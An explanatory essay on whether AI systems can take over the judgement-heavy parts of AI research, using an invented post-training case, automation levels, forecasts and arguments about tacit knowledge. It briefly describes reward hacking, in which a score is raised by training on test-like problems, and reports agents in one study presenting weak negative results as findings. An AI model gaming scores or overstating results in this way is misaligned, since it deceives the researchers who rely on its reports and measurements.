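# Can AI take over the insight-generating work of experienced AI researchers?

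## What experienced researchers do, and what it would mean to automate it

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems better. Programs were tuning the settings of neural networks long before chatbots existed, but by late 2026 automation had gone much further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) judges that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of research over to AI entirely, including most of the coding.

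In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI took over that work too, an improved system could carry out the next round of improvement itself, which the field calls recursive self-improvement.

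How far the intern is from the researcher depends on what researchers actually do, and a single case covers most of it.

### One turn of the research loop

People who improve models work in a loop of proposing a change, testing it, explaining the result, recording the lesson and choosing the next change. The case below and its numbers are invented, but every step in it is routine.

Suppose a team has a small language model that has just finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages of training, called post-training, make it useful. The team already has a post-training recipe that works but wants a friendlier model, so it adds 100,000 everyday conversations to the training examples. The new model is friendlier, but its score on a mathematics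 test drops from 62 to 55 per cent.

First the team has to find out whether the drop in score is real. Two training runs that differ only in chance factors, such as the order of the examples, end with slightly different scores, and this run-to-run noise can hide a real effect or look like one. So the team trains each recipe twice more. With three runs each, the old recipe scores 61, 62 and 63 and the new one 54, 55 and 57, so the drop is real. Launching those runs is execution, which means carrying out a step that somebody has already specified. Deciding to run them took judgement. Every run uses compute, the computing power available for training and experiments, and the team could have ignored the drop, or repeated each recipe ten times and had no compute left for the diagnosis.

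Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of judging, before the results are known, which problems and experiments are worth the effort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the term slightly more broadly, to include judging what to conclude from results. It measures taste in experiments by time, so a researcher with twice the taste of an expert baseline reaches the baseline's score in half the time on the same hardware.

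The team then guesses at the cause. The conversations might have crowded out the mathematics examples, which now make up a smaller share of the data. They might have taught the model to answer briefly, so that it skips working it needs. Or the model might be fine, and the marking script might be failing to recognise answers in a chattier style. Before anyone trains anything, an experienced member of the team spends half an hour reading forty of the wrong answers, rules out the marking script as the cause, and finds that the working in many answers stops early. If asked why they read the answers first, this person might only say that the drop looked familiar. Know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge, and much of the argument about automation is about how much of research consists of it.

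To test the suspicion about brevity, the team runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributes.

| Training data | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Old recipe | 62 |
| New recipe, all conversations | 55 |
| New recipe, mathematics examples back at their old share | 56 |
| New recipe without the 30,000 shortest conversations | 61 |
| New recipe without 30,000 conversations picked at random | 55 |

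Crowding out explains at most one point of the drop in score, which is within the noise, and short answers explain nearly all of it. A novice would leave out the random ablation in the bottom row, but without it, the recovery in the row above might come from having fewer conversations of any kind. Filtering the data, writing the code, watching the runs for crashes and plotting the scores are all execution. The researcher needed experience to choose these three ablations from dozens of possible ones and to see that the random one was necessary.

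The team could delete the short conversations, recover the lost points and stop there, with a single good result. An insight is a general lesson drawn from experiments that changes what a researcher tries next. Here it might be that short answers in one kind of training data shorten the model's reasoning everywhere, so the team should check answer lengths before adding any dataset. Unlike a score, this lesson implies predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Programming problems that need long reasoning should also have suffered, and factual recall should not have. The team checks, and both predictions hold. The lesson also suggests a better fix than deletion, which is to keep the short conversations and put a request for a brief reply in front of each, so that the model learns when to be brief. The team changes the recipe and writes all this down for the next project to start from, including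 the size of the model, since the effect may vanish in a larger one.

The team could have recovered the points more easily by adding practice problems modelled on the test until the score rose, without making the model any better at mathematics in general. That would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. An AI system told to raise a score can do the same.

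Insight and execution correspond roughly to two jobs at AI companies, research scientist and research engineer. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), research scientists' tasks include coming up with hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and allocating compute. Research engineers write the experiment code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect datasets. The jobs overlap, and an engineer hunting for a bug may well notice the broken-off working first.

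Execution on its own is easy to test, and AI has improved quickly on such tests. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the reported results, but it doesn't have to decide which experiment to run. Success rates were roughly 20 per cent in 2024, and AI systems had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

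### Six phases and six levels

A two-way split is too coarse for tracking automation. Economists who study automation in other occupations use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its closest entry to an AI researcher includes items as vague as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, offers a replacement in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

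In the mathematics case, the team decides that the drop deserves attention, designs the ablations, builds the filtered datasets, runs the training, analyses the scores and communicates the lesson in a note. Deciding, designing and analysing require the most insight, but the other phases require some too. For instance, the "run" phase includes monitoring the training and catching problems as they emerge, which can take experience. Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely when they call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks.

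Each task then gets a grade for how much of it AI does, from AL0 to AL5 in Pistillo and colleagues' notation. The upper grades assume an agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps, running code and using tools towards a goal. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. Here is how the grades apply to one task, finding out why the mathematics score fell.

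| Level | AI's part | In the mathematics case |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | The researcher reads the answers, picks the ablations and runs them unaided |
| AL1 | Marginal | The researcher asks a chatbot what commonly lowers mathematics scores, then works as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI drafts the filtering script; the researcher drives the work and reviews every line |
| AL3 | Collaborates | An agent builds and runs the ablations; the researcher chooses them and pieces the diagnosis together |
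| AL4 | Leads | The researcher asks why the score fell; the agent picks the ablations, runs them and returns a cause; the researcher corrects its course and approves the fix |
| AL5 | Autonomous | An agent notices the drop, finds the cause, records the lesson and changes the recipe with little or no human involvement |

The step from AL3 to AL4 is the one that matters for insight, because below AL4 a person still chooses every experiment, even if AI does a huge amount of the work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes an arrangement close to AL4. The person brings an idea, a plan and a list of what has already failed. The agent implements approaches, runs evaluations, analyses the outcomes and revises its own to-do list, for hours or days at a stretch. The guide warns that the agent may pursue an unproductive direction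 for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. This is a failure of taste, and it can happen even if the agent executes every experiment flawlessly.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. For example, AI systems with other ways of sharing results may never need to write a memo. Averages can also mislead. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be involved in most of a company's work on average while AI already leads every task in one line of research, so that an automated loop runs there unnoticed.

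For *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task in their own work on a five-level scale they devised. An AI system at L4 plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people have set. To reach L5, it must also identify the research objectives, however much of the other work it does alone. The levels the contributors assigned varied so much, from L2 to L4, that the report advises against giving a whole workflow one grade.

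### Search without lessons

Automated search has been improving the training of AI models for years without any insight. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. A hyperparameter search trains models with different settings, and more sophisticated versions use the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. Architecture search does the same for the layout of the network. In a well-known example from 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to propose designs for others, with each design's score as the reward. They trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time, to find a good image classifier.

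Suppose the team in the mathematics case had used such a tool. They would have let the program vary the share of conversations in the data and set it to maximise the average of the friendliness and mathematics scores. The program might have settled on a small share of conversations and a mathematics score of 59, a compromise between two aims that did not really conflict. It could not have discovered that answer length mattered, because length was not one of the settings it could vary. The share it found would also be of little use to the next project, which would have different data and need a new search.

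Search programs and language-model agents are not sharply distinct. Search programs build a statistical model of which settings work well together, and some reuse it across tasks. A language-model agent is not limited to a list of settings, since it can rewrite any line of the code. But it can also behave like a search program that costs more to run, trying changes and keeping only those that raise the score, without investigating why they worked or failed. The final score does not show whether it did this, so anyone who wants to know whether AI produces insight has to look at what it wrote down and whether that changed what it tried next.

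### The AI Scientist

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators released The AI Scientist, the first widely noticed attempt to connect all the steps of research. The system used language models to propose ideas, search the literature to see whether each was new, edit human-written starter code, run the experiments, plot the results, write a paper and grade it with an automated reviewer. A second version, in 2025, dropped the starter code and explored many experiments as a branching tree. *Nature* published an account of the work in March 2026. By then, other systems also connected ideas, experiments, analysis and drafting. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, lists Agent Laboratory and several others alongside both versions of The AI Scientist.

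A peer-review trial drew the most attention. With the organisers' agreement, the Sakana team sent three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a training penalty that was supposed to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways did not do so.

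This showed that a machine could go from idea to manuscript, and that reviewers who did not know the manuscript's origin could find it acceptable. It is much weaker evidence of insight. People had chosen which three papers to send, and workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than the main conference does. More importantly, reviewers judge a manuscript without checking whether its lesson is true beyond its own experiments, or whether learning it would help anyone, including the system, do better research. Publication in *Nature* does not change that, since the journal was vouching for the human team's account of its system. The AI Scientist also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little from its weaknesses about the agents of late 2026.

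### Why experts read the same evidence in opposite ways

More evidence has accumulated since then, but people still disagree. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that participants with strong opinions fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The two groups kept misunderstanding each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

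The report describes four such pictures. In the "explosion" version, AI does a growing share of research and each gain speeds up the next, so the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and then a hundredfold. In the "fizzle" version, automation also spreads, but a given amount of research input yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off. The third picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts limit the overall speed. If agents finish the ablations in minutes but the team still needs a day to decide which ones to run, each round still takes about a day. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so research may speed up a great deal with humans still at the centre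 of it.

Each view can explain evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A participant who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while one who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and thought that fixing them would bring a sudden improvement. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think the automation will speed itself up. People who expect slow progress reply that the first tasks to be automated are unusually easy to describe and grade, so the faster AI gets through them, the sooner progress will stall. AI's share of the coding has risen since the workshop, which fits both views.

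Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. That seems right for data on execution but too pessimistic as a general rule. The competing views predict different results for some of the indicators they list, such as how much compute companies devote to experiments designed by AI, and whether researchers keep running into new tasks that resist automation. Measurements of higher-level research work were missing. The workshop's organisers knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting direction, but by October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn could score models on their choice of experiments.

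There are three competing views on whether AI can take over the loop. The first is that the whole loop can be automated, because AI can learn to propose, explain and choose through training and practice, as it learned to code. The second is that experienced human judgement will remain necessary, because knowing which problems matter and what a messy result means depends on tacit knowledge that nobody can fully write down or score. The third is that computing power matters more than insight, because progress depends mainly on the number and size of the experiments a laboratory can run, regardless of who thinks of them.

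## The case that the whole loop can be automated

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that by the end of 2028 people will probably be able to ask an AI system for a better version of itself and get one with no further human help. He puts the chance above 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The reasoning is in *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro for Anthropic in June 2026. They argue that most progress in AI is incremental and that AI already does incremental work well. They add that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Even if models never acquire it, people who only set direction could steer far more research than they do now.

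### Small repairs and big ideas

Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. Anthropic's examples are the Transformer, the network design behind all current leading models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Favaro and Clark think AI is taking over this work, the "perspiration" in Edison's line that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration.

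In one reported example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken a person two or three days.

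That crash had a single cause, and anyone could see when it stopped. Other problems can be much harder to diagnose. In the invented case of the friendlier model, the team noticed the lower mathematics score at once, but it was hard to work out that short answers had caused it and that programming would suffer for the same reason. AI can already do most of the work if a year of progress consists mostly of repairs like the one for the crashed jobs. But if the repairs that matter need a diagnosis like the one in the mathematics case, progress can depend on insight even when it is entirely incremental.

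Anthropic's premise would also fail if rare big ideas accounted for most of the gain, and OpenAI's recent history gives some reason to suspect that they do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That shift looks more like a new idea than a repair, although making it work must have taken many repairs. To settle the question, a company would have to disclose how much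 each change contributed between two generations of its models, and companies have good commercial reasons not to.

### Taste as one more ability

Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. But models have learned to do other things they once couldn't, such as explaining why a joke is funny, reasoning about what another person believes and solving linguistic riddles. Favaro and Clark suggest that models may learn this kind of taste too, and they cite an early test in which newer models suggested better next steps in research sessions than older ones did.

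The comparison with jokes favors the case for automation, because people have written down vast numbers of jokes with explanations, and a reader can tell immediately whether an explanation works. Researchers may not learn whether a decision was right until weeks later, from a training run that few people hear about. But a company whose agents run thousands of experiments has a record of what they tried and what happened, and could train models on it.

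Anthropic itself describes how this premise could be false. In the first of its three scenarios for the future, the trend stalls because curves that looked exponential were S-shaped. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, and people would have to supply it because the scenario assumes that AI is bad at having such ideas. Progress could also stall for lack of chips or electricity, however good the models' judgement.

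Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability they can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. This is decent evidence about the abilities they measured, but weaker evidence about taste, which is much harder to measure. In the kind of stall they describe, models would keep getting better at running experiments but stop getting better at choosing them.

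### People who only set direction

If AI never acquires good taste, then on what Anthropic calls a conservative reading, people would spend most of their time setting direction, a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would handle the rest. Favaro and Clark expect the acceleration to compound even in that case.

If AI cannot learn to set research directions, Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up research. If direction-setting is 5 per cent of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can go at most 20 times faster. If it is 25 per cent, the limit is four times. Either would be an enormous change, but the acceleration could keep compounding only if better models also kept shrinking the part that people do, and in this scenario AI cannot learn that part.

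At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code, and employees now have far more ideas, tools and prototypes than the company can pursue. If ten times as many results need ten times as much judging, direction-setting will not stay at a single-digit share of the work for long. Even if it did, that would only show that research can become very fast with people still in the loop, which is the scenario Favaro and Clark think most likely on present evidence. Automating the whole loop also requires AI to acquire the taste to choose research directions.

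### From intern to researcher

OpenAI aims to automate the whole loop. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named as targets an automated research intern and, for March 2028, an automated researcher, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. By its own measurements, the company met the intern target on time.

The two goals differ in who defines the task. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people give the intern its tasks, whereas the researcher would be able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Much of the insight in the mathematics case went into turning a worrying score into a well-defined question, and OpenAI's intern would be given that question.

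OpenAI's agents are improving quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed independently rose from 23 to 46 per cent, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But OpenAI found that in the six months before its September announcement, someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

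Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. This may be because they plan badly, or because researchers enjoy planning and do not hand it over. Knowing why people intervene would be more informative. If they mostly step in to supply a password or a missing fact, better software could get OpenAI a long way towards its 2028 goal. But if the usual reason is that the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, the intern's rising success rate is weak evidence of when the researcher will arrive.

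### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects an automated researcher sooner than OpenAI does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately slowed. It defines this, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

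In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, saw only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

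They then made new estimates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
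| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are not independent, since several start from figures about Anthropic. The most important of those figures is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where research taste matters least.

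In the runs of the model that match METR's estimate, AI typically already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred this level of taste because their model requires it to explain how fast Anthropic seems to be moving. If the speed has another cause, the inference loses its support. Their definition also allows a Superhuman AI Researcher to have mediocre taste, because a huge number of fast agents might outperform the best people working without AI even while choosing worse experiments.

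The group acknowledges that it published in a hurry and could not firmly explain why its model had been wrong. It has erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, later revised to 75 per cent, whereas METR's estimate puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other prominent people who have reconsidered their forecasts since METR's report, but they were reacting to the same evidence. A second assessment that found a smaller acceleration, or attributed it to something other than AI, would remove most of the reason for expecting the change in 2027.

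### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that models can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems and that 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions. Of the 372, 42 per cent have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

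On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean code for the proof is about 17 million lines long, according to Huxiu.

Some of OpenAI's solutions use known tools where nobody had thought to use them. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Even if this is recombination, so is a good deal of human insight. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers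 could use them to do all sorts of new things. It is no longer reasonable to argue that AI cannot do research because language models only repeat what they have read.

But these results cover only part of the research loop. OpenAI gave the model its problems, so the model did not have to decide which questions were worth asking. Almost every result came from a separate prompt, so the collection does not show a model using what it learned from one problem on the next. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model got from a failed approach to a successful one.

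### From proofs to training runs

Pachocki thinks machine learning could be next, and that a "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had one of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

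The acceleration fits the idea that AI is already helping to improve pretraining, but larger models, better data or good human ideas would also lower log-perplexity. The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI used a small test set and changed how it splits text into units partway through the series. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

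A bigger problem with extending the result from mathematics to AI research is that proofs are easy to check. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine-tenths of its 4,000 problems, but those failures wasted only computing time. Suppose a laboratory instead tested 4,000 changes to a training recipe, of which 372 were real improvements, and run-to-run noise made one useless change in twenty look helpful. Even if the tests caught every real improvement, the laboratory would end up with 372 good changes and about 181 bad ones, and could not tell them apart from those results alone. It could repeat the runs, but each repeat takes compute. It would also have to repeat some of them on large models, because results from small ones do not always carry over. For example, Anthropic's agents devised a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale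 models.

Mistakes in mathematics are also found sooner. Within days of its release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. A false belief about what makes training work causes no visible error and can stay in a training recipe for a long time.

Someone who believes in full automation could reasonably reply that a laboratory does not need to be right about every change. It could adopt all 553 promising changes, train one large model, and keep the package if the model improved. That might work very well for raising scores. But the laboratory would not know which changes had helped or why, so it would have no new insight to guide the next round and would have to keep running wide searches.

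Theory might eventually make some of those searches unnecessary. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how agents at the start-up Resolution translated a major result in geometry into Lean in about a week, using an estimated $135,000 worth of model use. Resolution hopes to build on this work to study why trained networks do well on examples they have not seen. If theorems could predict how a recipe would behave in a large model, part of machine learning would become as checkable as mathematics. But the theorems would rest on assumptions about training, and researchers would need experiments to test whether real training runs met them.

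After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that AI still lacks know-how in particular fields, working pipelines and experiments, according to Huxiu. Machine-learning researchers need these, while mathematicians can do without most of them. Inferring that AI can do machine-learning research because it can do mathematics would look sound if agents could correctly predict, from small, noisy runs alone, which changes would help a large model and by how much. The inference would look doubtful if models that solve famous open problems kept choosing experiments badly when each test was expensive and its result unclear.

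## The case that experienced human judgement stays necessary

People who think AI research will keep needing experienced researchers hold one of two views, which are easy to confuse. Some think today's systems cannot do the work yet, but would not be surprised if a model released next year could. Others think companies' current methods cannot produce a system that can, so experienced researchers will be needed until someone changes how models learn.

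One experiment supports the "not yet" view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on, and both finished with more than half of their model budget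 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they graded. On one of the questions, an OpenAI model with a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways, so the harness probably didn't cause the failures. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues limit their conclusion to "today's agents" and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

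Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make the stronger claim that the shortcomings are "inherent" to how companies train and deploy language models, so larger models and better harnesses would not remove them. They do not think AI scientists are impossible, and they recommend training models against scientific simulations and giving them a lasting record of beliefs that the models can revise. Their argument is about the natural sciences, and they exempt mathematics, where a proof checker responds within seconds. Machine learning falls between the two, since a small training run returns a score in minutes and a large one takes months.

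Both views depend on the claim that research judgement is unusually hard for a machine to acquire. The oldest argument for that claim predates today's chatbots by about sixty years.

### Know-how that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. Medical students can read a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognise it only by practising at the bedside under a teacher. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small cues while focusing on the whole they form, and focusing on the cues themselves spoils the performance. A teacher can help, but pupils always have to work out part of the skill for themselves.

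Research seems to involve a lot of this kind of recognition. The person in the mathematics case recognised a pattern much as a doctor does. The drop in score looked familiar, so they read the wrong answers first.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a good example in physicists' attempts to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories tried to build one. A considerable literature on the device soon appeared, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up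 because they could not find out why.

Secrecy was part of the problem, since some scientists deliberately held back details. But even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand their lasers. One scientist had four theories of how they worked, all of which contradicted each other. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

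So experienced people can be wrong about why their own methods work, and can teach those false beliefs to others. This should worry anyone who relies on experienced judgement in model training, where a recipe can also work for reasons nobody has understood.

A team that receives another team's code, data and settings can repeat a training run almost exactly, whereas the British physicists could not copy a laser exactly. But the second team may still not know which settings mattered and why, and it needs to know that to choose the next experiment.

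Much of this knowledge is easy to state once somebody has noticed it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement of how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported very high values for about twenty years, and no Western laboratory could match them until a Moscow physicist worked for some weeks with a group from Glasgow. The Glasgow group learned three things only by watching: to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread, to spend half as long pumping out the air before trial runs, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days after the result seemed final.

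Collins separates five kinds of knowledge that people pass on this way. The examples from model training are invented.

| Kind | Why nobody says it | Example from model training |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret or has no room to print it | A company does not publish its mixture of training data |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that the learner needs to hear it | Everyone on a team reads sample answers before trusting a score |
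| Ostensive | Words do not convey it, so someone has to point | How the training curve looks just before a run fails |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | A team's usual way of shuffling data happens to prevent a fault |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | A researcher senses that a result is too good to be true |

An AI system that observed everything a team did could in principle pick up the first four. The fifth is the hardest, but recognising a face is one of Polanyi's own examples of knowledge we cannot put into words, and neural networks learned to do it from labelled photographs although nobody could write down the rules. Polanyi's argument is a serious problem for programmers who have to spell out every step, but much less of one for a system that learns from examples.

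If a machine can learn tacit knowledge from examples, whether it can learn research judgement depends in practice on whether enough examples exist. Some may already be in print. *The Relic Condition* (2026) argues that scholars' publications expose the thresholds and rules of thumb they use, even those they never state. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) looks for the unwritten decisions behind a machine-learning paper in the code of related papers, the output of test runs and habits shared by many programmers.

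### The failed attempts that papers leave out

A paper on model training normally describes the recipe that worked. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measures some of what such papers leave out. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent of these requirements. Liu and colleagues also examined 24,008 attempts by agents at the engineering problems in the RE-Bench benchmark. Failed runs accounted for 90 per cent of the money spent, and a conventional write-up of the best solution would not mention them.

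Such papers record what researchers concluded, but little of what they tried first or when they gave up. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on them therefore cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a study of simulated discovery in which language models extended known results but missed anomalies that should have made them drop an earlier idea. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), which explores the use of AI in designing a particle detector, likens AI to an "unusually well-read but inexperienced newcomer".

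But AI companies have logs of their own failed runs, and such records can be very valuable. Bisht and colleagues mention a 2016 chemistry study in which a machine-learning model learned from unpublished failed experiments and then predicted better than experienced chemists which conditions would produce new compounds. This counts against the view that present methods are the obstacle, because the study applied an ordinary learning method to unusual data.

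Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can use a record of failure. On five RE-Bench problems, one agent received a conventional write-up of a reference solution. A second agent received the same write-up plus a structured record of earlier agents' attempts, excluding any that had beaten the reference. The second agent found a useful first step sooner on every problem. On one problem, it took nine minutes to settle on an idea that the first agent reached after six and a half hours.

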